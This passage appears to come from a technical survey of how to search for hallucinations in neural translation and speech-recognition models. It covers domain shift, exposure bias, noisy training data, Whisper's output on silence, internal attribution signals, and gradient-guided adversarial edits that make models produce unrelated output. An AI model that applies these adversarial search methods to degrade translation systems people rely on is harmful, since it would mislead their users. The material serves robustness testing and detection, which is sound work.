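Unknown words cannot explain all of the drop, because the technology sentences have the most of them but score much better than the subtitles or the Koran. Müller and colleagues also conclude from the second model that the other domains are not inherently harder than medicine. That is convincing for law but less so for subtitles and the Koran, where scores stayed low even after training on similar text.

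One of the researchers counted the hallucinations by hand, without knowing which system had produced each translation. He judged whether each translation conveyed the source and, separately, whether it was fluent, which he judged without seeing the source. He counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the source.

| Translations | Medicine | Average of the other four domains |
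|---|---|---|
| Neural model | 2% | 35% |
| Older statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The human references indicate the error in the count, which is small compared with 35 per cent. The statistical system, which has to account for every part of the source, rarely hallucinated, yet its average BLEU score outside medicine was 11.8, almost the same as the neural model's 11.7. Two systems with similar average BLEU scores can therefore fail in very different ways, and someone searching for hallucinations will miss the difference if they look only at those scores.

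The 35 per cent probably includes some translations that are wrong but not detached from the source. For example, the model turned a sentence comparing Turkish and Chinese production into one ending with "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a type of cell used to make drugs. The output kept the figure of 1.3 per cent and the mention of production, but the word "Chinese" apparently led the model into a familiar medical phrase.

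Even allowing for such cases, a failure rate of roughly one in three sentences is far higher than the one in 38 that Xu and colleagues got by inserting tokens. However, the medical model had an unusually narrow training set. General-purpose systems train on many kinds of text, so domains unfamiliar to them are harder to find.

### Exposure bias

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same five domains to ask why unfamiliar text has this effect. They suspected the way that models learn. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise:

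loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_J | y₁ … y_{J−1}, x)]

Here y is the reference translation, so the model always predicts the next token after a correct beginning. When it translates a new sentence, it continues from its own earlier tokens, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained only to continue correct beginnings may rely too much on the earlier tokens, so that a bad start leads to a bad continuation.

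To test this, Wang and Sennrich paired unfamiliar source sentences with "distractors", random medical sentences of the same length as the correct translations. They then measured the probability that the medical model gave to each token of the correct translations and the distractors. The correct translations had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, the probabilities were about the same, so once a hallucination had started, the model was about as likely to continue it as it was to continue a correct translation. For medical sources, the gap at the start was much larger, which made the model less likely to start producing a distractor.

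One of their examples fits this account. The model translated a Koran verse, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So hearken not to those who deny"), as "Do not drive or use machines". The opening "Do not" suits the verse, but the rest is a standard warning about medicines.

If exposure bias contributes to hallucinations, a training method that avoids it should reduce them. Minimum risk training lets the model generate several translations of each source and scores each one as a whole. It minimises the expected error, or risk:

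risk = Σ P̃(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over the sampled translations ỹ. P̃ is the model's probability for each sample, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, and Δ is the error, here 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. Here are invented figures for three samples:

| Sample for "Wir haben ihn gefunden" | Error | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not pass it. | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
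| We have found it. | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| We found him. | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The risk falls from 0.68 to 0.28 as probability moves from the hallucination to the correct translation. The model generates the samples itself, so it learns from its own bad starts as well as from correct ones.

Wang and Sennrich first trained their models in the usual way, then continued with minimum risk training on four samples per source. They did this with and without label smoothing, a common technique that makes a model less certain of each token. Two native German speakers judged the translations. The table shows the percentage of translations outside medicine that were hallucinations, for three beam sizes, where a beam of 1 is greedy decoding.

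| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| Label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Minimum risk training helped in all six comparisons, although the figures for beams of 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per system. It also widened the gap in probability between correct translations and distractors. But it never removed much more than a fifth of the hallucinations, so exposure bias is at most a partial cause. Unlike standard training, the method also rewards overlap between whole sentences, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this reward from that of training on the model's own outputs.

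Larger beams produced more hallucinations with every kind of training. A larger beam keeps more of the unlikely openings, and some of these lead to the most probable complete translation. In the 2018 insertion experiments, however, greedy decoding hallucinated more often than beam search. Those experiments used a recurrent network and perturbed ordinary sentences, so neither result shows which decoding method is riskier in general. It is safest to test unfamiliar text with both the decoding method users will get and a large beam.

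### Mismatched pairs in the training data

Exposure bias may explain why a model continues a bad translation, but not why one input leads to a loop and another to a copied sentence. The experiment with mismatched pairs described at the start is relevant to this difference. Raunak and colleagues tried four patterns of noise, independently varying only whether the German sources and the English targets were all different or came from 21 sentences, each used a thousand times.

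| German sources | English targets | Hallucinations | Oscillations | Copies of a training sentence | BLEU on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | All different | 33.33% | 0% | 0% | 33.75 |
| All different | 21 repeated | 42.85% | 4.76% | 38.09% | 33.26 |
| 21 repeated | All different | not given | 76.19% | 0% | 34.03 |
| 21 repeated | 21 repeated | not given | not given | not given | 33.89 |
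| No added pairs | No added pairs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.65 |

With 21 test sentences, the difference between 33 and 43 per cent is only two sentences, and those two patterns had the opposite order in the English–German direction (14.28 and 9.52 per cent). The high rate of oscillation with repeated sources is more reliable, since it was also by far the highest in that direction.

When both sides repeated, each German sentence always appeared with the same wrong translation. The model scored 100 BLEU against these false pairs, which it had learned perfectly. It therefore always gave an unrelated translation for those 21 sentences.

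All the models translated the same German sentence, about an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future. The clean model translated it correctly. With repeated targets, the output was about a football player's victory. With repeated sources, it began with the same words as the looping translation about pizzas. With repetition on both sides, it was "that is what she said".

Raunak and colleagues suggest that repeated sources make the decoder unstable, because it has to learn many different outputs for one input. Repeated targets instead push the encoder to represent different inputs in the same way. They didn't test this explanation in detail, but the results still suggest where to look:

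- If a source sentence appears many times in the training data with different translations, try that exact sentence and check the output for loops.
- If a target sentence appears with many different sources, try new sentences from the same collection as those sources and check the output for copies.

The second suggestion works on sentences outside the model's training data. None of the 21 test sources was in the training data for the model with repeated targets, but the noise included other sentences from the same larger collection.

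A developer would not have noticed any of this from ordinary test scores. Only repeated targets lowered the score, and only by 0.4 points. The ordinary test sentences came from the same collection as the clean pairs, while most of the noise came from elsewhere, so the test barely covered the kind of text affected by the noise.

### Nonsense, wrong labels and rare languages

The "dog" example combined a repeated word, a false language label and a language with little training data, so it does not show which of these mattered. A searcher could separate them with a few extra translations:

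- Enter "dog" 19 times as English and translate it into French.
- Enter "dog" once as Maori.
- Enter "kurī", the Maori word for dog, 19 times as Maori.

For instance, if only the last test produces a prophecy, repetition is enough to cause one without a false label. Every number of repetitions up to about 30 is also worth trying, since the number affected the output in 2018.

Repeated words in the input make hallucinations harder to detect automatically. A string of 19 identical words contains the same four-word sequence 16 times, so Raunak and colleagues' repetition rule would flag an output only if it repeated a four-word sequence at least 18 times. A similarity score or a human reader is more useful for this kind of input.

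Random strings such as "ag ag ag" are harder to judge. Copying the string would be a reasonable output, but a sentence about the tribes of Israel is plainly wrong. Motherboard reports that the language setting for "ag" was Somali, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, reports that it was Irish.

Output is easier to judge when the input is meaningful text labelled as the wrong language. Motherboard took an English question about why the translations were so weird, broke up its words with stray spaces and labelled it Somali. Google Translate returned "It is a great way to make it so much better". Anyone who reads English can see that this does not preserve the question. However, these reports contain only striking examples and do not count the attempts that produced nothing interesting.

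Text in a rare language can be far from the training data without being nonsense, and the hallucination rates for unaltered text in the first section were highest for such languages. Someone who cannot read the language can translate a sentence into it and then back, as in the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*. GDELT, which monitors the world's news, used Google Translate to translate an English sentence about the UN Human Rights Office in Colombia into other languages. It then used a second, openly available model to translate the results back into English.

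When translated back into English from widely used languages, the sentence varied only slightly. The translation from Marathi was a fluent statement about children who now serve at a Jehovah's Witnesses office in the United States. The one from Azerbaijani included "Braille, accommodations, and a dimension". Readers can spot such failures without knowing Marathi by comparing the output with the original English sentence. But Google's translation into Marathi might also contain errors, so a Marathi speaker would need to check it before anyone attributed the failure to the second model.

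An input that causes hallucinations in one target language will probably not do so in another, so each translation direction needs its own search. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, 2,178 English sentences produced hallucinations in Chinese, but only 5 to 19 of them did so in each of the other target languages.

### Silence and noise in speech models

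Some encoder-decoder models take audio instead of text, such as OpenAI's Whisper, which can transcribe speech or translate it into English. The correct output for a recording without speech is empty, so you can count hallucinations without a reference or knowledge of the language.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence. The model produced text for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35 per cent of these outputs. Other outputs credited volunteer subtitlers, which suggests that the phrases come from video captions in the training data. The same closing caption could appear over many different sounds, much like the pattern in which many sources share a repeated target.

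In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found higher rates for the same model and showed how much those rates depend on what counts as output.

| Audio without speech | Clips | Wrote words | Wrote anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column includes outputs that consist of a single full stop. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also counts any non-empty output as a hallucination, while Barański and colleagues ignore punctuation. The figures of 40.3 and 89.9 per cent both exclude bare punctuation, so that choice does not explain the gap between them. The clips and settings also differed. For instance, Barański and colleagues set the language to English, while Zolkepli did not specify one.

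Clip length also matters. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined 200 recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1 per cent of the one-second clips, 11.6 per cent of the ten-second clips and 62.3 per cent of the thirty-second clips. Very short and very long clips are therefore the best to try first.

Non-speech sound can also serve as a perturbation. Barański and colleagues added such sounds before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of sound caused detectable hallucinations in 0.3 per cent of cases, and thirty seconds caused them in 44.5 per cent. In a related test, increasing the beam size from 1 to 5 raised the hallucination rate from 19.5 to 28.2 per cent. Larger beams had a similar effect on translations of unfamiliar text.

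Zolkepli searched real recordings for two signs of failure: a token repeated at least six times in a row, and words in the output where a separate speech detector detected no speech. These signs appeared in 54.7 per cent of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with a lot of background noise, but in only 0.41 per cent of clips from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube audio cut to the parts with speech. Carefully prepared speech collections are therefore a poor place to search for failures.

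Speech models also hallucinate more on speech that is unlike their training data. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on collections of recordings from courtrooms, medical consultations, air traffic control and other settings. It measured how far each collection was from a standard set of audiobook recordings by comparing a network's internal representations of the two. This distance correlated with the increase in hallucinations at 0.91. Someone looking for hallucinations could use it to rank collections before running the model, although the correlation is based on only about ten collections.

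Newer systems that attach a large language model to an audio encoder have the same weakness. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) tested two of them in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*. Hallucination rates ranged from 1.1 to 6.3 per cent on parliamentary speeches, but were 15.8 and 20.6 per cent on noisy telephone calls. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic rule used to detect hallucinations found fewer than half of those that people had marked in a sample of the speeches.

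All of these rates are for transcription. Waldendorf and colleagues also tested translation, but they labelled the worst-scoring 5 per cent of translations as hallucinations, so that test cannot give a rate. Developers seem to expect the problem in translation too. In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) describe an NVIDIA model that transcribes and translates 25 European languages. They trained it on 36,000 hours of non-speech audio with empty outputs, and assigned these recordings random language pairs so that the model would also learn to output nothing for such audio when translating.

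The obvious test is to run silent and noisy clips through such a model in translation mode, with several language settings, and count the outputs that contain words. The test should also include real speech, because a model that never produces any words would pass a test made up only of silence and noise. In Zolkepli's comparison, one version of Whisper that was trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio produced words for only 16.7 per cent of the quiet clips. But it recovered only 41.1 per cent of the phrases people had spoken, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3.

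## Signs inside the model that it is losing the source

The methods described so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. A searcher with white-box access can also measure how much the model relied on the source while translating. These measurements require no reference translation and no knowledge of either language, so the searcher can use them to rank thousands of candidate inputs and read only the most suspicious translations.

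### Attention entropy

Cross-attention weights are the easiest thing to measure, because the model computes them anyway. Each output token has a row of these weights, one per source token. Entropy measures how evenly a row is spread:

H = −(a₁ ln a₁ + a₂ ln a₂ + … + a_n ln a_n)

| Weights on four source tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 0.17 |

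A low value can be normal, since a decoder translating "is" as "ist" should concentrate on one word. It is suspicious when the decoder concentrates on the same token throughout the translation, especially an uninformative one such as the final full stop.

Raunak and colleagues measured attention in the last decoder layer for the memorised and random sentences in their insertion experiment.

| Average | Memorised | Random |
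|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 1.85 | 2.70 |
| Weight on the last source token | 0.35 | 0.25 |

If Raunak and colleagues used natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.85 corresponds to attention spread evenly over about six tokens, and 2.70 to about fifteen. Earlier researchers had seen similarly narrow attention in hallucinated translations, so they took their result as further evidence that memorisation and hallucination are linked.

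Sentence length may explain part of the difference. Entropy cannot exceed ln n for a sentence of n tokens (2.08 for eight tokens), and some of the most memorised sentences, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam.", are very short. Ranking seeds by entropy is therefore more reliable among sentences of similar length.

Entropy also has no natural cut-off below which it is too low. One alternative is to measure how much a translation's attention differs from the attention in many good translations. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations and omissions, includes a detector of this kind, but notes that enough good translations can be hard to obtain for low-resource languages.

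### Why attention weights can mislead

An attention weight shows how much of a token's vector goes into the average, but the token's contribution also depends on the vector's length. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while the word "train" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The end token then adds a vector of length 0.08, and "train" adds one of length 0.4, so "train" contributes more despite its smaller weight.

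In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando and colleagues found that the end token in trained translation models often had a large attention weight but contributed almost nothing to the layer's output. The more weight it had, the more the output came from the unfinished translation. The end token therefore seems to let the decoder briefly skip the source, which is reasonable when it is finishing a word that the tokenizer has split. A high weight on the end token can be a sign of either a hallucination or ordinary grammar.

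Ferrando and colleagues also compared both measures with human word alignments for 508 German–English sentence pairs. Attention weights had an error rate of 47.7 per cent, against 38.8 per cent for their own measure of contribution. This is some evidence that contributions are less noisy, although agreement with human alignments does not prove that a measure describes the model correctly.

### Dividing a prediction between the source and the output so far

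Each predicted token has a source contribution and a prefix contribution, which add up to 100 per cent. The prefix is the output tokens already written. The first token has no prefix, so its source contribution is 100 per cent.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, calculated these shares with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards:

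1. Give the predicted token a total relevance of 1.
2. Divide the relevance of each unit in the network among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions.
3. Repeat this layer by layer. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes to the encoder.
4. At the bottom, add up the relevance of the source tokens and, separately, of the prefix tokens.

For example, suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2. The first two receive 0.45 and 0.15, and the third receives nothing. The total relevance stays the same at every step, so the source and prefix shares always add up to 1.

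Voita and colleagues applied this to an English–French model and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs. Source contribution normally fell as the translation got longer, so a low value late in a sentence is not suspicious by itself. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even if the false prefix was only one token long.

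ALTI+, the method that Ferrando and colleagues developed, works forwards instead. Each attention block's output is a sum of vectors, one from each input token, and ALTI+ gives more credit to vectors that lie closer to the sum:

contribution of token i = max(0, |s| − |s − vᵢ|) ÷ the total of this quantity over all tokens

Here s is the sum, vᵢ is the vector from token i, and the bars mean adding up the absolute values of a vector's numbers. If token A gives (3, 2) and token B gives (1, 0), the sum is (4, 2), with a length of 6. A's distance from the sum is 1 and B's is 5. Subtracting each from 6 gives scores of 5 and 1, so A contributes 83 per cent and B 17 per cent.

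ALTI+ then multiplies the contributions along each path through the layers and adds up the results. If 70 per cent of a decoder vector comes from one encoder state, and half of that state comes from the word "zug", then "zug" contributes 35 per cent of the decoder vector through this path. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ over relevance propagation because it takes less computation. However, it leaves out the final step, which turns the last decoder vector into word probabilities, so it cannot explain why one word received a higher probability than another.

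### Disturbing the prefix

Ferrando and colleagues used ALTI+ in the experiment mentioned at the start. They inserted an unknown token into the decoder's prefix and found that the model made little use of the source in the resulting hallucinations.

This experiment suggests that a bad start can be enough to disconnect the rest of the translation from the source. It does not provide inputs to try, because users cannot normally edit the prefix, but a searcher could prioritize source edits that change the first output token. Checking each candidate takes only one decoding step.

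Ferrando and colleagues also measured source contribution in a multilingual model on ordinary text, and found it was much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish. They suggest that a prefix in a low-resource language may affect the model in the same way as a disturbed prefix. That would fit the high hallucination rates for such languages, but they say the idea needs more research.

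Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, ran a similar test on models that translate videos of sign language into text. One model had trained with glosses, written labels for individual signs, and the other without them. The researchers forced the German translation of a weather forecast to start with "ab den" ("from the"). The model trained without glosses ignored the signer and continued with a fluent sentence about rain or snow easing in the Alps from the afternoon. The gloss-trained model abandoned the false start and wrote about a low over the North Sea bringing snow, which was closer to the correct translation. These are selected examples, not a measured rate, but the same contrast appeared with several other false starts.

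They also developed a way to measure reliance on the source that starts by removing it. The model scores the same output token with the right video, with no video and with the wrong video. One of the resulting measures is:

margin = ln P(token | right video) − ln P(token | no video or wrong video, whichever is higher)

If the token's probability is 0.60 with the right video and at most 0.05 with a wrong one, the margin is 2.48. If the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55, the margin is only 0.09, so the model could have guessed the token from the prefix alone. The same calculation would work for text, with another sentence in place of the wrong video.

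In the models trained with glosses, a combination of such measures detected hallucinations better than the model's confidence did, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83 on two datasets, against 0.65 and 0.62 for confidence. In the models trained without glosses, confidence worked about as well as the combination. However, Hamidullah and colleagues counted any sentence with at least one unsupported content word as a hallucination, so we can infer little from these figures about detecting translations that are fully detached from the source.

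### Which symptoms appear in real hallucinations

Forcing a false prefix on a model may not have the same effect as a hallucination that the model produces by itself. Xu and colleagues tested this on their pairs of good and hallucinated translations from perturbed English sentences, using relevance propagation. They examined three hypotheses about what happens during a hallucination:

- **Low contribution:** the source as a whole contributes less than usual.
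- **Local contribution:** only a few source tokens contribute much.
- **Static contribution:** the same source tokens contribute at every step.

The source share was slightly higher in hallucinations than in good translations, by about 0.1, which contradicts the hypothesis that the source contributes less in hallucinations. The end token does not explain the difference, since it received 10.8 per cent of the source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2 per cent in good translations.

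To test the local hypothesis, they counted the source tokens whose average contribution exceeded a threshold. To test the static hypothesis, they measured the cosine similarity between the contributions at successive steps, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. For example, with three source tokens, contributions of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) followed by (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) have a similarity of 0.26, as expected when the model moves on to the next word. If the second set were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the similarity would be 0.99.

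The next table gives the difference between hallucinated and good translations in standard deviations. It also shows the result of using attention weights instead of relevance.

| Measure | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that contribute much, relevance | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Same, attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Similarity between steps, relevance | +3.16 | +2.16 |
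| Same, attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |

With relevance, both hypotheses held for both kinds of hallucination, and similarity between steps gave the clearest separation. With attention, the differences reversed for fluent hallucinations, the kind most likely to mislead a reader. The differences in the first two rows are probably somewhat too large, because Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that separated the two groups best.

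Tang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite of the local pattern. They measured source contributions with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients as the input changes from a blank sentence to the real one. The entropy of these contributions averaged 3.91 in badly rated translations, which they treated as hallucinations, and 3.51 in good ones, so contributions were more spread out in the hallucinations.

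Both results can be true, because Tang and colleagues calculated entropy at each step, while Xu and colleagues first averaged the contributions over the whole translation. Here are two invented patterns for four source tokens:

| Contributions during the translation | Entropy at each step | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 from a different token at each step | 0.17 | 1.39 |
| 0.4 from the first token and 0.2 from each of the others, at every step | 1.33 | 1.33 |

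The second pattern is more spread out at each step but less spread out once the steps are averaged. It doesn't change from step to step, as in the hallucinations Xu and colleagues described. Voita and colleagues likewise found high and nearly constant entropy after a random prefix. A searcher who uses entropy should therefore choose between the per-step and averaged versions before deciding whether a high or a low value is suspicious.

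The failure of the low-contribution hypothesis is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In the earlier comparison of detectors, low source contribution, measured with ALTI+, identified fully detached hallucinations almost perfectly. Dale and colleagues also used ALTI+ to choose among alternative translations of 200 sentences, over half of which had originally produced hallucinations. Choosing the alternative with the highest source contribution cut hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.

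The two studies used different languages and attribution methods, and one examined perturbed sentences while the other examined natural ones. Voita and colleagues found that relevance propagation attributed more to the end token than to any other source token, whereas ALTI+ attributed almost nothing to it in cross-attention. A total that includes uninformative tokens can stay high even if the model has stopped using the content of the sentence. Until someone runs both methods on the same hallucinations, it makes sense to record both the total source contribution and how much it changes between steps.

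### A detector built from these symptoms

Xu and colleagues trained a network with fewer than 400 parameters to recognise hallucinations from nine numbers, which measured the contributions of the first and last source tokens and the similarity between steps. They trained it on about 1,000 translations, roughly half of them hallucinations that came from perturbed sentences.

They then tested it on natural hallucinations that three bilingual annotators had identified. The German–English test set had 189 hallucinations among 423 translations of EU legislation, and the English–Chinese set had 111 among 408 translations of TED talks. In the table, F1 combines precision with the share of hallucinations found, and 100 is perfect.

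| Detector | AUC, German–English | AUC, English–Chinese | F1, German–English | F1, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance features | 91.4 | 96.5 | 81.2 | 86.4 |
| Same features from attention | 70.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 47.7 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 | 65.0 | 58.9 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial errors | 45.6 | 93.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 |
| Model's own probability | 37.7 | 49.8 | 6.2 | 51.1 |

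The relevance detector was the only one that worked well on both sets. This is good evidence that perturbed and natural hallucinations look similar inside the model. The detector depended most on similarity between steps. Without it, the AUC fell to 76.6 and 80.0, while removing the contributions of individual tokens barely changed the AUC.

The model's probability detected hallucinations no better than guessing, although it was among the better detectors in Guerreiro and colleagues' German–English data. Xu and colleagues found that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words could have high ones. The legal text may have made this worse, so probability is a risky way to rank inputs from an unfamiliar domain.

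Nearly half of the German–English test translations were hallucinations, which makes the task much easier than a real search. Xu and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 ordinary English news sentences into Chinese. Of the 20 translations the relevance detector ranked most suspicious, 45 per cent were hallucinations. Nine translations were in the most suspicious 1 per cent for both this detector and LASER, and 89 per cent of those (presumably eight) were hallucinations. Requiring two detectors to agree saves a lot of reading but will miss some hallucinations.

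The detector also missed some failures triggered by unfamiliar words in the source. For example, it accepted a translation that began "THAT THE WOULD BE CONSIDERED IN THE COMMUNITY" for a German legal clause, written in capitals, about goods sent for exhibition. Xu and colleagues attribute such errors to a long stretch of rare tokens that the model could not translate, rather than to a decoder that had stopped following the source. Searches that use misspellings or capitals often produce rare tokens, so the detector may miss some of the failures they find.

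### Competing explanations

The symptoms show that something has gone wrong, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The decoder is unstable, so a small disturbance grows at each step | A more stable decoder should hallucinate less |
| The decoder acts as a language model and follows its own output | Source contribution should fall, and a bad prefix should be enough to cause a hallucination |
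| The model has memorised some training sentences | Failures should cluster around those sentences, and the same symptoms should appear when the model processes them |

The evidence for an unstable decoder is the weakest. In the 2018 experiments, a network that cannot behave chaotically hallucinated more. Raunak and colleagues describe attempts to fix hallucination on this basis as inconclusive.

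The prefix experiments support the language-model explanation. Voita and colleagues also found that minimum risk training, which reduces exposure bias, gave their model the highest source contribution after a random prefix. More training data also raised source contribution in ordinary translation. The main evidence against this explanation is Xu and colleagues' finding that total source contribution did not fall. However, a decoder that draws on the same few source tokens at every step may still be following its own output.

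Memorization explains why some sentences are much more fragile than others. In *Stronger Inductive Biases for Sample-Efficient and Controllable Neural Machine Translation*, Xu (2023) tested whether symptoms of memorization are already present in the training data. She selected 200 German–English training pairs whose English side resembled a repetitive hallucination and 200 whose English side resembled a fluent one. She then measured source contributions while the model predicted the English side of these pairs, and compared them with the contributions for 200 random pairs.

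The selected pairs showed the same signs. Fewer source tokens contributed much (by 0.96 and 0.90 standard deviations), and contributions changed less between steps (by 1.38 and 1.16 standard deviations). Xu concludes that the model had memorised the English sentences while ignoring much of the German. Some of these pairs may have been mismatched, so that the German would not have helped predict the English. Either way, someone with the training data could look for pairs whose contributions change little between steps and perturb their source sentences first. The model can score an existing pair in a single pass, without generating a translation, so this ranking would use none of the query budget.

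## Letting an optimiser choose the change

Most of the searches described so far try every change on a list or pick changes at random. An optimiser uses the model's gradients, or the results of earlier attempts, to choose what to try next. This can greatly reduce the number of translations needed. However, an optimiser looks for inputs that score well on its objective, and most published attacks on translation models use objectives that measure bad translations in general rather than hallucinations in particular.

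### The problem and its scores

For a seed x, the task becomes:

maximise D(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ k

D is a number that should rise as the translation of x′ becomes less related to the source, and d and k limit the edit as before. A yes-or-no test is not enough to guide the search, because nearly every candidate gets a "no" and the optimiser has no way to rank them by how close they came to a hallucination.

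*Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (2019) states the problem in nearly this form. Its score is −log P(y | x′), where x′ is the changed input and y is the reference translation, so the optimiser looks for inputs that make the correct translation improbable. White-box methods need a gradient, and this score has one because it changes smoothly with the input vectors. The translation has no useful gradient because it stays the same until it jumps to different words.

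But when the correct translation has a low probability, the model could write a paraphrase, a wrong name or an unrelated sentence instead. The score also counts every token of y equally, although in Wang and Sennrich's experiment only the first few tokens of a correct translation were clearly more probable than those of an unrelated one. Giving the first few tokens more weight might therefore produce more hallucinations, but none of the attacks below weights them this way.

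Four other scores suit a hallucination search better, but an output can rate highly on any of them without being a hallucination.

| Score to maximise | Access needed | How an output can score well without being a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Few words in common with the first translation | Output only | It is a paraphrase, or it correctly translates an edit that changed the meaning |
| Low similarity between source and output, for example with LaBSE | Output only | It leaves out part of the sentence, or a misspelling confuses the similarity program |
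| Low source contribution | Model's weights | It is long or predictable, since the source share normally falls as the output grows |
| Excessive length | Output only | It is wordy but accurate, or the edit made the source longer |

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an edit that changes the meaning of a sentence. An earlier method turned a sentence about two men playing on a street corner into one about two men playing frisbee in the park. The German translation changed completely, as it should have.

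Low source contribution is also a flawed score because the total source share did not fall in the hallucinations Xu and colleagues studied. Similarity between steps may be a better score to maximise.

An optimiser also makes a score's faults more serious. Suppose LaBSE gives a badly wrong score to one sentence pair in a thousand. A random search of 100 candidates would probably miss such pairs, but an optimiser guided by LaBSE scores would tend to find one. It is safer to guide the search with one score and judge the results with another.

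### Estimating the effect of a swap

A white-box searcher can estimate what a token swap will do without running the model on it. Let e_old be the vector of the current token, e_new the vector of its replacement, and g the gradient of the score at that position. Then:

change in score ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. In an example with invented vectors, "heute" ("today") in the earlier seed "der zug kommt heute spät ." has the vector (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−1, 2).

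| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "heute" | Estimated change | Cosine with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| morgen ("tomorrow") | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 1.00 |
| jetzt ("now") | (1.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 | −0.95 |
| blau ("blue") | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.95 |

"blau" ranks first by the estimate, but the estimate is based on the assumption that the score changes linearly, which is least reliable for distant tokens. *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* uses the cosine in the last column, which measures only direction. "morgen" ranks first by the cosine, even though its estimated effect is much smaller than that of "blau".

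Because the estimates are rough, it helps to check the best ones. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, repeat these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at every position in the sentence.
2. At each position, list the 50 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Run the model with each of these tokens and measure the real score.
4. Keep the best swap and start again.

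They report that strong results depend on checking at least ten tokens per position. For a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 37,000, step 3 takes up to 1,000 measurements per round, compared with 740,000 for testing every swap. The same method works for insertions if the searcher first inserts any token in the chosen place, then looks for a better replacement.

### Changing characters

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a method that uses gradients to choose character changes in the input to text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to translation from German, French and Czech into English. Their models read words as sequences of characters and used recurrent networks to translate them.

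Their attack could replace, insert or delete a character, or swap two neighbours. It rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, because a change like "nacht" ("night") to "nackt" ("naked") ought to change the translation. To check the gradient estimates, they took each word of the German test sentences, made the character replacement with the largest estimated increase in loss, and measured the real increase. The rank correlation between the estimated and real increases was 0.61, which is high enough to shortlist edits but not to choose a single one with confidence.

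They first tried only to lower translation quality, by editing every word once. The table gives the German–English BLEU scores after these edits. Without edits, the model scored about 32.

| Edit to every word | Chosen by gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a character | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insert a character | 3.91 | 4.31 |
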